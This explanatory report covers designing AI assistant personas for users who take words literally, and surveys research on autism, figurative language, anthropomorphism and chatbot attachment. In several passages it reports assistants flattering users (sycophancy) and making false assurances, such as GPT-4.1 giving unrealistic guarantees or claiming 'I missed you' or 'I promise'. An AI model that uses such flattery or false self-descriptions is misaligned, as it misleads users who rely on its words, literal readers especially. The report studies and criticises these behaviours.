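# Designing an AI assistant's character for users who take its words literally

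## What is an assistant's character, and why does literal reading matter?

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language, in writing or by voice. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two of the best known. These programs run on large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. An assistant's character, or persona, consists of the stable traits, the tone and the ways of talking about itself that a developer gives it.

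Much of an assistant's character comes from the way people talk to one another. An assistant may greet a returning user with "I missed you", or end a hard conversation with "I'm always here for you". Most people take such sentences as gestures, but some take them as information. Literal reading means taking a sentence at face value, without the social or figurative meaning that most people would add. Someone who reads "I'm always here for you" literally may reasonably plan around the assistant always being available.

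### The people and the terms

Researchers and clinicians have long associated literal reading with autism, though how strong the link is is a question for research. Autism is a lifelong developmental condition. Autistic people differ from most people in how they communicate and read social situations, and many have intense interests, a strong preference for routine, or unusual sensitivity to sound, light or touch. The range is wide and includes people who do not speak and people who write for a living. "Neurodivergent" is a broader term for anyone whose mind develops or works differently from most people's, including autistic people and people with ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder).

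Researchers also use questionnaires to measure autistic traits in the general population. A high score is not a diagnosis, so a finding about high scorers may not hold for autistic people. Many older accounts of autism rely on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, feel or intend.

The remaining terms concern how users and assistants interact. Anthropomorphism is attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human, as when a driver calls a car stubborn. Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness and comfort from another and is distressed by losing them. Psychologists dispute whether bonds with chatbots qualify. Dependence is reliance on the assistant that the user finds hard to reduce and that displaces other relationships or the user's own judgement. Routine use, such as fixing spreadsheets with a chatbot every morning,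 does not count. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

### How developers make a character

A language model has no fixed character after its first training and will continue a sermon or a shopping list in the matching style. Developers then train it further on conversations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier edition of the company's public document on how its models should behave, describes the assistant as the one participant that the model plays in those conversations. "I" in a ChatGPT reply therefore refers to a role that a model has learned to fill. The model learned the role's vocabulary from human writing, in which people who say "I missed you" often mean it.

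Developers steer this training with a written specification. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company writes its specification mainly for people to read and debate, and usually aims it zero to three months ahead of what its models already do. Personality, safety limits and the expression of uncertainty often need different training techniques, and each can go wrong in its own way. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in situations the training did not cover. So a published rule is good evidence of what a company intends, but weaker evidence of how its model will behave with users.

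*SpecEval* (2025) measured that gap by testing 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about behaviour, and found inconsistencies of up to 20 percent. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 broke a rule about being "rationally optimistic" by giving a user unrealistic guarantees, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered balanced encouragement. Both models are old now, but this type of failure still matters because a literal reader will rely on a guarantee.

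The assistant receives more instructions with each conversation. A system prompt is text that a company places before the user's first message, and it can set a name, a tone or a list of forbidden topics. OpenAI separates its own system messages from developer messages, which come from firms building products on the model. Users often see neither, but they have some controls of their own, such as custom instructions (standing requests about tone, for instance) and memory, which carries information from earlier conversations into new ones.

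These instructions can conflict, so OpenAI ranks them. Its own fixed rules come first, then its system messages, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and last a layer of defaults that it calls guidelines. Tone and style are among these guidelines, so the model may change them in response to cues alone. Truthfulness and objectivity rank one level higher, as OpenAI explained in March 2026, and only an explicit instruction should change them. A user who writes affectionately may therefore get affection back without asking for it. Someone who expects requests to be explicit could easily miss that their own tone prompted the change and think the assistant changed on its own.

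The same model can have very different characters. A general assistant is a tool for many tasks, and its friendliness makes it more pleasant to use. A companion app, such as Replika, is a chatbot that a firm sells as a friend or partner, so the relationship is the product. A firm can build a companion from a general model largely by writing the right developer message, and OpenAI stated in 2025 that it aimed to give developers "broad latitude". People also turn to general assistants for company, so the two categories overlap.

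### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and argued in the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". Five values now organise the guidance: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The journalist Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summed up the first as grasping what people actually want rather than following instructions word for word. OpenAI is trying to stop its models from reading people too literally. This report addresses the reverse problem, in which users take the assistant's words literally.

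Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The German site KIberblick, in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), reported a rule that the model must not claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows that it has. Under this rule, a stock phrase such as "I'll remember that" is acceptable only if the memory feature has stored the item. Two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company had added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits", along with clearer principles on how its models should relate to teenagers.

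An earlier edition of OpenAI's Model Spec set a default style that was "warm, empathetic, and helpful", as *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes. In the October 2026 revision, OpenAI removed most of its style guidance and left style to adapt to what people prefer. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, noted that "kindness" and the sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious" were gone, and objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style. The change could help or harm literal readers. A model with no standing instruction to sound warm may produce fewer empty endearments, but a model that adapts to users' preferences will also produce them for a user who wants them and believes them.

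OpenAI has kept a firmer default for opinions. Newsroom America reported that a user may ask the model to argue one side, but that the model should not assume a user wants this based only on what it thinks they want to hear.

OpenAI addresses reliance mostly through the value of human agency, which it explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In March 2026 it also pointed to a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI has begun to test for emotional reliance too, and included a benchmark for it in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on an update to ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 mental health experts worked on that update, and OpenAI reported 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of its standards. Those figures cover its work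 on distress in general, so they don't measure reliance alone. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's Spec consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution emphasizes character and virtue. The text Anthropic published in January 2026 sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people live by. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to, and this explicitly includes telling white lies to be kind. The standard covers sincere assertions, so a role-play that the user has set up does not breach it.

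Anthropic judges reliance on Claude by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and that is fine. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

Exempting anything short of a sincere assertion from the honesty rule makes a sentence like "I missed you" hard to classify. People who share the convention mostly treat it as a greeting, so it doesn't deceive them, but to a literal reader it is a false assertion. OpenAI's guidance contains a similar tension because it counts following relevant social norms as part of care, and those norms permit many sentences that a strict honesty rule would not.

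### Five stock sentences

The sentences below are so common in human conversation that most people barely notice them. The last column assumes an ordinary chat assistant that runs when the user sends a message.

| Sentence | What most hearers take from it | What a literal reader may hear | Is that true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm always here for you" | You matter, and you are welcome to come back | The assistant will be available at any moment, indefinitely | No. Services fail, accounts hit usage limits, companies retire models |
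| "I missed you" | Welcome back | The assistant noticed the absence and felt it | No. Nothing runs on the user's behalf between messages |
| "I promise" | I am serious about this | The assistant has bound itself to do something and will do it | Rarely. It holds only for things the product can reliably do |
| "I understand exactly how you feel" | I sympathise | The assistant has complete and accurate knowledge of the user's feelings | No. It has the user's words and little else |
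| "That's a brilliant idea" | I like your enthusiasm, go on | The assistant has judged the idea and found it outstanding | Sometimes, but the sentence alone does not settle it |

Whether "I missed you" is true does not depend on whether a language model can feel anything, which philosophers and AI companies dispute. Missing someone takes time, and during the week the user was away, the model was processing other people's messages. Stored notes and a date may allow it to calculate that a week has passed, but it does this when the user returns.

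Promises fail for a more mundane reason, which is that the assistant may not remember them or be around to keep them. An assistant that promises on Monday to ask on Friday about a job interview may have no record of the promise by then, depending on the memory settings. Even a single conversation can grow too long for the model to process. ChatGPT then keeps the newest and most relevant parts and drops others, and the user may not be aware of it, as OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 edition. An assistant can still make some sound promises, such as to keep to short sentences for the rest of a brief chat, or to send a reminder where the product has a working reminder function.

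The word "exactly" is the problem in "I understand exactly how you feel". A model can often name a likely emotion from what someone writes. But as OpenAI put it when explaining why it writes detailed rules, an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and it rarely knows the user's full situation. A literal reader who believes the sentence might leave out facts that would have changed the advice, because they think the assistant already has them.

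"That's a brilliant idea" differs from the other phrases because it concerns the user's work and may well be correct. Its value depends on how often the assistant says the same about poor ideas. If an assistant praises good and bad plans at the same rate, the praise carries no information and shouldn't change the user's confidence in the plan. Most people discount routine praise without thinking about it, but someone who takes it literally may invest their savings in the plan.

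The literal reader understands what these sentences say. Four of the five are false, or nearly always false, when an assistant produces them. Other readers aren't misled because they silently replace the false sentence with a truer one.

### The design problem

Developers could have the assistant make fewer false statements without losing much. For example, "You can come back to this conversation whenever the service is running" is clumsy but true. Rewording solves only part of the problem, though.

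An assistant answers the tenth version of a question as evenly as the first. It shows no impatience, has no facial expression to decode, and keeps to the user's chosen subject for as long as the user likes. These are real advantages for someone who finds conversation with people tiring or hard to predict. They are also a good reason to want the character to be consistent, meaning recognisably the same within a conversation, between conversations and across model updates. But people value these qualities in a friend too. Even if everything the assistant said were true, its patience and predictability might still encourage attachment, perhaps more so because the user had learned to trust its words.

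A developer therefore has to decide separately what the assistant may claim about itself and the user, and how much of its steadiness to keep. That steadiness makes the assistant easy to talk to, but it may also draw some people into dependence. Making the assistant colder or less predictable would take away what these users came for and would not make its statements true.

The developer also has to decide without knowing who is reading, because nothing in a typed message reliably shows that its writer will take the reply literally. A rule for literal readers must either apply to everyone, including the many who enjoy phrases like "I missed you" and know they aren't literal, or apply only when a user asks for it. But a user who takes "I missed you" as a plain report has no particular reason to ask.

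## Do autistic people take words more literally?

Leo Kanner, one of the first psychiatrists to describe autism, noted in 1943 that his patients tended to take figures of speech literally (Ponciano, Vicente and colleagues, 2025, *Making beds and dying of boredom literally*). Many autistic people say the same of themselves, but laboratory results are less clear. Autistic adults who speak fluently usually understand figures of speech the way most people do, though often more slowly, and the average difference in accuracy is small. A minority take them much more literally.

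### Five kinds of indirect language

Someone may follow one kind of indirect language easily and struggle with another. *Language in autism* (Schaeffer, Abd El-Raziq and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research on each kind, mainly in autistic people whose grammar is as good as their peers'.

| Kind | Example | What studies of autistic people find |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor (describing one thing as another) | A very warm room is "an oven" | Mixed results |
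| Idiom (a fixed phrase whose words don't give its meaning) | "Kick the bucket", for dying | Widespread difficulty |
| Irony (saying something plainly false to make a point) | "What a wonderful day", said in the rain | Difficulty in many studies; in some newer ones, correct answers reached in a different way |
| Indirect request | "Can you pass me the salt?" | Little difficulty when the wording is conventional |
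| Implied meaning, or implicature (what the hearer must work out) | "Some students failed", so not all of them did | Mostly no difference, with some contrary results |

One explanation for this pattern is that a listener can work out a request for salt from the words and some general knowledge, but has to consider the speaker's point of view to understand irony. A liar and an ironist may say the same false sentence, and the listener has to judge whether the speaker expects them to know it is false. *Figurative language processing in atypical populations* describes a study of six kinds of expression in which even typical children found irony among the most challenging.

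### Pictures, metaphors and hints

Ponciano and colleagues tested whether autistic children go through a phase of interpreting sentences strictly word by word. They compared 42 autistic children aged four to nine with 124 non-autistic children of similar vocabulary, though they estimated the second group's vocabulary from age instead of testing it. Each child heard common Spanish sentences, such as "Juan makes the bed", and picked one of three pictures for each sentence. The correct picture showed either the everyday meaning (Juan arranging the sheets) or the word-by-word meaning (Juan building a bed), and the other two fitted neither.

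Autistic children chose the right picture 77 percent of the time and non-autistic children 84 percent, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The autistic children were slower, at about 3.9 seconds against 3.1, but they were also slower on plain sentences such as "Tomás is asleep", so the delay was not specific to figurative language. If literal meanings came to them more easily, they should have done better than their peers on the pictures of literal meanings, but they did no better overall and slightly worse for metaphors, idioms and exaggerations.

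The autistic children also varied far more than the others. Twenty-five performed much like their peers, nine got almost everything right and four did poorly throughout. The remaining four resembled the literal readers in clinical descriptions. They found the word-by-word picture every time but the everyday one only about half the time. These four had no obvious similarities in intelligence, vocabulary or severity of autism. With so few children and only 14 scored sentences each, the study can't show how common such readers are.

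Ponciano and colleagues deliberately never showed children the literal and everyday pictures side by side, because they were measuring whether children could understand each meaning, not which one they preferred. A child who understood the everyday meaning of "make the bed" but preferred the literal one therefore had no way to show that preference.

In *Online Metaphor Comprehension in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorders* (O'Shea, Cersosimo and Engelhardt, 2024), 18 autistic and 22 non-autistic university students heard newly invented metaphors and chose from pictures that included a literal interpretation. For "the cup with the ears", the pictures showed a cup with handles, a cup without handles, and a cup beside a boy pointing at his ears. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the metaphorical meaning.

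The two groups did differ in speed. Non-autistic students took a fifth of a second longer to understand a metaphor than a literal sentence, while autistic students took almost a full second longer. Eye tracking showed that the autistic students looked longer at both the right picture and the literal one. O'Shea and colleagues took this as difficulty in setting the literal meaning aside, while other researchers have read similar eye movements as uncertainty between two meanings. Speech runs at three or four words a second, so the conversation may have moved on by the time the listener has understood. Someone typing to a chatbot can take as long as they need, but understanding the metaphor still takes extra effort.

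Hints are different because the words are plain but the speaker leaves the message unsaid. Wilson and Bishop (2022), in *Stage 2 registered report*, followed up their earlier experiment on hints. In that experiment, 66 autistic and 118 non-autistic adults listened to short conversations and answered a question about each with "yes", "no" or "don't know". After allowing for grammar and vocabulary, Wilson and Bishop found that autistic participants were over twice as likely as non-autistic participants to choose an answer most people would call wrong. They were over five times as likely to answer "don't know".

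When Wilson and Bishop then removed the "don't know" option, autistic participants answered most of those items correctly, so they could often work out the hint but had preferred not to commit to an answer. The researchers suspected that these participants preferred certainty and explicit communication.

Wilson and Bishop published their methods and predictions for the follow-up before collecting data. They asked 102 autistic and 109 non-autistic adults to answer "yes", "maybe yes", "maybe no" or "no". In one item, a person asked whether they heard what the police said replies that lots of trains were going past. Wilson and Bishop expected autistic adults to be nearly as accurate as the others but much less confident. Both differences were small. Autistic participants averaged 35.8 correct answers out of 40, compared with 37.3 for the others, and gave a firm "yes" or "no" to about 19 items,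 compared with 23. The groups did equally well on a grammar test. As with the Spanish children, a few autistic participants scored far below the rest.

The "don't know" button may explain much of the large gap in the first experiment. But the version with the button may be closer to ordinary life, where people can leave a hint unresolved. An autistic user who isn't sure what an assistant is hinting at may not act on the hint, even if they could have guessed its meaning. Almost three-quarters of the autistic adults in the follow-up had a degree or were studying for one, so the small gap found there may not hold for autistic people with learning disabilities.

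### Competing explanations

The most familiar explanation is the theory-of-mind account, which holds that understanding non-literal language requires inferring what the speaker intends, and that many autistic people find this hard. Francesca Happé reported in 1993 that autistic people's grasp of metaphor was associated with their ability to infer what someone thinks, and their grasp of irony with the harder skill of inferring what one person thinks about another's thoughts. But even the autistic participants who passed all her theory-of-mind tests did worse than typical adults on some stories, so this can't be the whole explanation.

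A second proposed explanation for literal interpretation is difficulty with executive function, the mental skills people use to control their thinking. In this account, the literal meaning comes to mind first, and someone who has trouble suppressing it or switching away from it doesn't move on to the intended meaning. Limited working memory could have the same effect if a listener has to hold both meanings in mind before choosing one.

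*Accounting for the preference for literal meanings in ASC* (autism spectrum conditions) argues that both accounts, poor suppression and weak theory of mind, presuppose the preference they are meant to explain. A person needs to suppress a literal meaning only if it has come strongly to mind. Likewise, someone who hears "lawyers are sharks" needs to puzzle over the speaker's intentions only if they first took it as a claim about fish. On some models of language, most listeners do neither, because they reach the figurative meaning directly. Poor suppression or weak theory of mind would then cause literal reading only in people who already lean towards literal meanings. The objection depends on those models, however, and on others listeners do activate parts of the literal meaning and then suppress them.

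In the third account, the difficulty comes from weak language skills in general. Courtenay Norbury found in 2005 that children with language impairments struggled with metaphors whether or not they were autistic. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give this account considerable support. O'Shea and colleagues cite one in which about 60 percent of the variation between studies in the size of the gap between autistic and non-autistic groups was associated with participants' verbal ability. Among people with strong verbal skills, the gap was small or absent. The 60 percent figure does not mean that verbal ability explains 60 percent of any one person's difficulty.

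Kalandadze, Braeken and colleagues (2021), in *Metaphor Comprehension in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, show how a general language difference can look like a problem with metaphor. They gave 28 autistic and 31 non-autistic young people in Norway the same words in literal and metaphorical sentences, such as "bear" for the animal and for a big, strong person. The autistic group scored lower overall and had weaker vocabularies, but both groups found metaphors harder by a similar amount. Out of 24 items of each type, autistic participants got six fewer metaphorical items right than literal ones, and non-autistic participants got five fewer. Differences between participants accounted for 39 percent of the variation in responses, compared with 14 percent for differences between items.

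Language skill probably isn't the whole explanation, however. Wilson and Bishop cite two meta-analyses that found differences in understanding metaphors, idioms and proverbs even between groups matched on verbal ability. *Novel metaphor processing in young autistic children* (2025) reports that autistic children processed new metaphors differently, without impairment or delay, and suggests that language level is not the main factor. In *Literalism in Autistic People*, Vicente, Michel and Petrolini (2023) point out that weak language skills can explain why someone fails to understand an idiom, but not why they settle on its literal meaning. Children with developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty with learning and using language, also struggle with figurative language but do not show the same literal bias.

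Vicente and colleagues propose that the bias comes first and trace it to prediction. Listeners constantly guess what a speaker will say and mean. If autistic people have less confidence in their own guesses, they may fall back on the safest interpretation, which is usually the literal one. This would fit the many "don't know" answers in Wilson and Bishop's first experiment, but their second experiment gives it only modest support because the difference in confidence was small.

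*Accounting for the preference for literal meanings in ASC* proposes that the bias comes from strict rule-following instead. Typical children seem to read more literally at five or six than at three or four, around the age when many become strict about rules. Theory of mind and mental control improve over those years, so a lack of either is a poor explanation for the change. Literal reading in autism might similarly be part of a wider tendency to stick to conventions. This link is still a hypothesis, and literal reading may have different causes in the two groups.

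These accounts call for different remedies. If vocabulary is the obstacle, simpler words should help. If the obstacle is people's low confidence in their own guesses, simpler words would not solve the problem while the assistant still hinted, and it would do better to state its meaning outright.

### Understanding at a cost

Autistic people can interpret idioms correctly and still have to work hard to do it. *Communication in Autistic Adults* (de Marchena, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) quotes an autistic person who has memorised so many idioms that "I can instantly translate them in my head". This person would score well on a test of familiar idioms, yet wishes that people paid more attention to ambiguity. Memorising idioms also doesn't help someone understand a phrase they have never met.

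Autistic people don't avoid figurative language either. The title of *Shutdowns Are Like You’re Stuck on the Blue Screen of Death* is a comparison from a study of how autistic adults describe shutdowns. The paper also cites two studies in which autistic children and adults outperformed peers of similar age and language skill at inventing new metaphors. An assistant that removed every metaphor from its replies because a user was autistic would be acting on a stereotype.

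Most of these experiments treat the majority's interpretation as correct. The double empathy view, which autistic scholars largely developed, questions that assumption. On this view, conversations between autistic and non-autistic people break down because each side misreads the other. Davis and Crompton (2021), in *What Do New Findings About Social Interaction in Autistic Adults Mean for Neurodevelopmental Research?*, likewise describe these difficulties as misattunement in both directions.

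De Marchena and colleagues review evidence that non-autistic people struggle to work out what autistic people are thinking, and that rapport improves when autistic people talk to each other. Many autistic people consider it polite to ask questions to check they have understood, but non-autistic people often take these questions as rude or as a challenge to authority.

This evidence is mostly about rapport and impressions, so it doesn't explain why autistic students needed longer to understand a recorded metaphor. It does change who might be expected to adapt, and De Marchena and colleagues recommend that non-autistic people adjust their own expectations and behaviour. A developer can do something similar by having an assistant treat "Do you mean that literally?" as an ordinary question and answer it without hinting that the user has missed something.

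### Who else may read literally

Autistic people vary widely in language skill, and the experiments mostly leave out those with the greatest difficulties. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish autistic people with typical grammar from those who speak but have impaired grammar or sound structure, and from those who speak little or not at all. In the long-term studies that de Marchena and colleagues review, 35 to 46 percent of adults diagnosed in childhood took a version of an autism assessment meant for people who do not speak in phrases. Even among autistic adults fluent enough to answer questions about themselves, 46 percent screened positive for developmental language disorder. Results from university students are therefore weak evidence of how people with these difficulties would read a chatbot's replies.

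People with intellectual disabilities may also misread figurative language, whether or not they are autistic. Wilson and Bishop expect this group to have broader difficulties with language. If so, an assistant would need to simplify its sentences as well as avoid idioms. *Irony Processing in Adults with ADHD* notes that young children and people using a second language find irony especially hard. For second-language users, the difficulty depends on proficiency, so someone may need plain wording in English but not in their first language.

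There is little evidence on ADHD, and most of it comes from children. In studies, children with ADHD have had trouble with metaphors, idioms and irony, and their wider problems with language in context remain after researchers control for general language ability. It is too early to assume the same of adults. Autism and ADHD also overlap, and 19 of the 102 autistic adults in Wilson and Bishop's follow-up also had ADHD.

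### Misreading an idiom and believing a claim

"I'm dying of boredom" and a chatbot's "I missed you" can both mislead a literal reader. To understand the first, the reader has to set aside the usual meaning of "dying". "I missed you" contains no figure of speech, so a user can understand the words correctly and still be wrong to believe them. To avoid that mistake, they need to know something about how the assistant works.

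How well people understand idioms is therefore a poor guide to whether they will believe an assistant. Someone who misunderstands "kick the bucket" may know precisely how language models work. And a person who, like most people, takes "I'm always here for you" to mean "you are welcome to come back" may still believe that the assistant is fond of them.

Of the five kinds of indirect language, irony is the closest to an assistant saying "I missed you", because the listener has to judge whether the speaker means the words. But irony usually comes with a clue, such as rain outside the window when someone praises the weather. Nothing on the screen contradicts "I missed you", and the sentence is more believable if the assistant remembers last week's conversation.

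None of the experiments described here tested that kind of belief. Ponciano and colleagues and O'Shea and colleagues asked participants to match sentences to pictures, and Wilson and Bishop asked them what one character in a video meant by a reply to another. Wilson and Bishop caution that people may need different skills to interpret a remark they overhear than one addressed to them. A direct test would have an assistant tell returning users that it had missed them, then ask what they thought it had been doing while they were away.

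## Are autistic people likelier to see a person in the machine and grow attached?

A user who believes a chatbot missed them must think it has a mind. Psychologists have studied whether autistic people are more likely than others to see minds in objects and, more recently, whether they grow more attached to chatbots. In surveys of adults, people with more autistic traits show both tendencies slightly more. But most of these surveys sampled the general population, and they can't show why the link exists.

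### Why people see minds in objects

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory of anthropomorphism. The first factor is knowledge. People know from experience what being human is like, so human explanations come to mind first, especially for things that look or sound human. The second is the desire to understand and predict what is around them, which people can partly satisfy by explaining a chaotic printer as being "in a bad mood". The third is the desire for company, and someone who lacks human company may look for it in a pet or a car.

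Almost everyone thinks of human explanations for what a chatbot does, because it talks. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026) notes that chatbots built on language models routinely refer to themselves in the first person and use expressions of knowledge and feeling.

Autistic people might differ from others in how much they want connection and predictability, the two motives for anthropomorphising. Gao, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, found that adults and adolescents with more autistic traits were lonelier. They also cite experiments in which feeling disconnected from others made people anthropomorphise more. Someone who finds people hard to read may also want predictable surroundings more.

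The wish for predictability could also lead some people to like a machine because it is easier to predict than a mind, whereas in the three-factor theory people see a mind in a thing because they can't otherwise predict it. Dubois-Sage, Jacquet and colleagues (2024), in *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot*, suggest that autistic people may find robots easier to interact with because robots are simpler and more predictable than humans, though most of their evidence comes from children.

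If autistic people have a weak theory of mind, meaning they find it hard to work out what others think, they might even anthropomorphize objects less. In some experiments, most people who watch an animation of moving shapes describe the shapes as if they had intentions, while autistic people more often describe the movements mechanically. But in other experiments, autistic people reason about the thoughts of animals and cartoon characters as well as non-autistic people, or better.

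*Anthropomorphic tendencies in autism* (Clutterbuck, Shah and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to reconcile these results by separating how often someone attributes thoughts from how accurately they do it. A person may freely attribute thoughts to both people and objects and still misjudge what the people are thinking. Accuracy can be judged only for people, because objects such as pens have no thoughts.

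### Awkward printers and lonely toys

White and Remington (2019) surveyed 350 autistic and non-autistic adults about how they regard everyday objects. The autistic adults reported 0.45 standard deviations more anthropomorphism in their current lives. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, an autistic participant picked at random would outscore a non-autistic one about 62 percent of the time. The two groups hardly differed in how they remembered treating their childhood toys.

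Clutterbuck and colleagues studied the question after autistic students told them that White and Remington's findings matched their own experience. They surveyed 492 adults from the general population in the UK and again found that anthropomorphism rose with autistic traits. But after they adjusted for age and sex, autistic traits accounted for only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in scores. The 62 people who reached the usual threshold for referral to an autism assessment averaged 17 out of 60 for current anthropomorphism, and the rest averaged 14.

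They also found that the questionnaire did not seem to measure the same thing in people with many autistic traits as in people with few. After they cut it from 20 questions to the nine that worked best, anthropomorphism still rose slightly across the whole range of traits, but the gap between people above and below the referral threshold was no longer statistically significant.

Gao and colleagues gave the nine-question version to 685 adults and 145 adolescents aged 12 to 14 in China. Among the adults, the correlation between autistic traits and current anthropomorphism was .27, which means the two scores share about 7 percent of their variation (the square of the correlation). For 254 students who also completed a longer and more reliable questionnaire on autistic traits, the correlation was .46, or 21 percent. So the size of the link depends heavily on how researchers measure traits, and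 the small British figure may be partly due to a crude ten-question measure.

In the longer questionnaire, trouble with the social side of conversation had by far the strongest connection with current anthropomorphism. Rigid habits had a weak connection, and social aloofness had none once the other traits were taken into account. The conversation measure is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring literal reading, although people rated themselves and the questions covered much more than taking words at face value.

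Gao and colleagues measured loneliness in 217 of the adults, and by their estimates it explained only about a fifth of the link between autistic traits and anthropomorphism. Among equally lonely adults, those with more autistic traits still anthropomorphised more. An assistant that relieved a user's loneliness would therefore not necessarily stop them seeing a person in it.

In contrast, the adolescents' autistic traits had no link with current anthropomorphism. After Gao and colleagues allowed for loneliness and for how many classmates named each adolescent as a best friend, those with more traits reported less anthropomorphism overall and remembered less of it from childhood. The researchers suggest that people with more autistic traits may start to anthropomorphise later than others and continue after others stop.

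The difference between the adult and adolescent results may instead come from who rated the traits. Adults rated their own, but parents rated the adolescents'. Some adults may be more willing than others to agree with unusual statements about themselves, which would raise their scores on both questionnaires and create a link between the two scores. This effect could not occur when parents rated the traits. Whichever explanation is right, these results give developers no basis for assuming that an autistic 13-year-old is especially likely to see a person in a chatbot.

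The questions limit what these results mean for assistants. Only four of the nine concern adult life: whether a computer or printer is being "deliberately awkward", whether a computer slows down on purpose after someone shouts at it, whether it works better if it feels wanted, and whether the weather turns bad to ruin a social event. Most of these are about things working against the person, and Gao and colleagues note that some autistic people find such experiences distressing. Believing that a printer is spiteful is very different from believing that a chatbot is fond of you.

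People may also agree with these statements without meaning them literally. Someone who ticks "very much so" for the awkward printer may be joking, while a literal reader may take the item as a serious question about whether printers have intentions. If autistic and non-autistic people read the questions differently, as some research on figurative language would suggest, their scores are hard to compare.

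### From seeing a mind to feeling attached

For *Theory of Mind and Social Anxiety in Emotional Attachment to AI Chatbots* (2025), Suriano, Fabio and Plebe surveyed 286 Italians aged 18 to 35 who used ChatGPT at least once a week. The correlation between autistic traits and emotional attachment to ChatGPT was .176, which means the two shared about 3 percent of their variation. If both scores followed a bell curve, a developer who guessed that a user in the upper half for autistic traits was also in the upper half for attachment would be right about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

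Few participants seem to have been attached to ChatGPT. Suriano and colleagues adapted a questionnaire that marketing researchers use to measure brand loyalty, replacing the brand with ChatGPT in statements such as "I feel affection for ChatGPT". Participants scored twelve statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and their totals averaged 21.7, or about 1.8 per statement. The paper also lists a lowest total of 9, but the minimum possible with this scoring is 12, so at least one detail of the scoring is wrong. More important, people can feel affection for a brand without seeking comfort from it in a crisis, so the questionnaire may not measure that kind of attachment.

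The researchers also tested two explanations for the link between autistic traits and attachment. They measured theory of mind by asking people to name the emotion in 36 photographs of eyes, and people who did worse reported more attachment. They estimated that this accounted for about three-tenths of the link. Social anxiety rose strongly with autistic traits but accounted for essentially none of the link. Suriano and colleagues suggest that talking to a chatbot takes less social effort than talking to a person, which would matter most to people who find others' emotions hard to read.

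That explanation is tentative. The researchers set a significance threshold of .003 to limit chance findings across many tests, and the two key results for theory of mind missed it, with p-values of .004 and .006. The photograph test also has critics, and it measures a skill that people don't need for reading text on a screen.

A later survey of 327 young adults by Suriano and co-workers also measured anthropomorphism and loneliness. Anthropomorphism and weaker theory of mind statistically accounted for much of the link between autistic traits and attachment, while loneliness and social anxiety did not contribute significantly. These results fit two explanations equally well. Some users may grow attached because they see more of a person in the chatbot, or the attachment may come first, since people who have grown fond of something often start to talk about it as if it were human.

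Loneliness seems to matter more among people who have sought out a companion. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active users of AI companions and found that lonelier people reported more intimacy with their AI companions. The strength of this link varied with age and with how secure people felt in relationships generally. This does not contradict the Italian results, because people who download a companion app may want quite different things from people who open ChatGPT to fix an essay. Whether using a chatbot makes people more or less lonely is a separate question.

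### Why these surveys can't show that autism causes attachment

Suriano and colleagues' participants averaged 20.7 out of 50 on a measure of autistic traits, for which 29 is a common clinical cut-off. Given the spread they report, only about a tenth of participants would have reached 29. The correlation therefore comes mostly from differences among people well below the cut-off, and the trend may not hold for diagnosed autistic adults. Some of them have spent years learning how other people use words, and may be more careful than most about what a machine says.

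Another condition, such as depression, could raise both scores. The traits questionnaire includes the statement "I enjoy chatting in company", and disagreeing adds a point to the autistic traits score. Someone who is depressed may disagree because they have withdrawn from friends, and may turn to ChatGPT for comfort for the same reason. A survey would then find a link between autistic traits and attachment even if autism played no part in the attachment.

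Asking everyone only once also can't show whether autistic traits led to the attachment or the attachment changed how people answered the questionnaire. Autism begins in early childhood, so a bond with ChatGPT can't cause it, but someone who now spends most evenings talking to a chatbot might truthfully report a preference for doing things alone. Estimating how much of the link passes through anthropomorphism or theory of mind doesn't solve the problem, because researchers have to assume the order of causes before they can make the estimate.

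The 286 participants were also an unusual group. Recruitment began with WhatsApp messages to personal contacts and spread by word of mouth and social media, and more than two-thirds were students. All participants used ChatGPT weekly, so the survey missed people who had tried it and stopped because they found it unpleasant. If many autistic people give up on chatbots early and only the enthusiasts remain, a survey of current users will overstate how attached autistic people tend to become.

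White and Remington did study autistic adults, but they asked about objects, not attachment to chatbots. Their result can't simply be combined with Suriano's to show that autism leads to anthropomorphism and then to attachment, because the two studies involved different people and used different measures. The surveys also didn't cover ADHD or other forms of neurodivergence, so they provide no estimate for those users.

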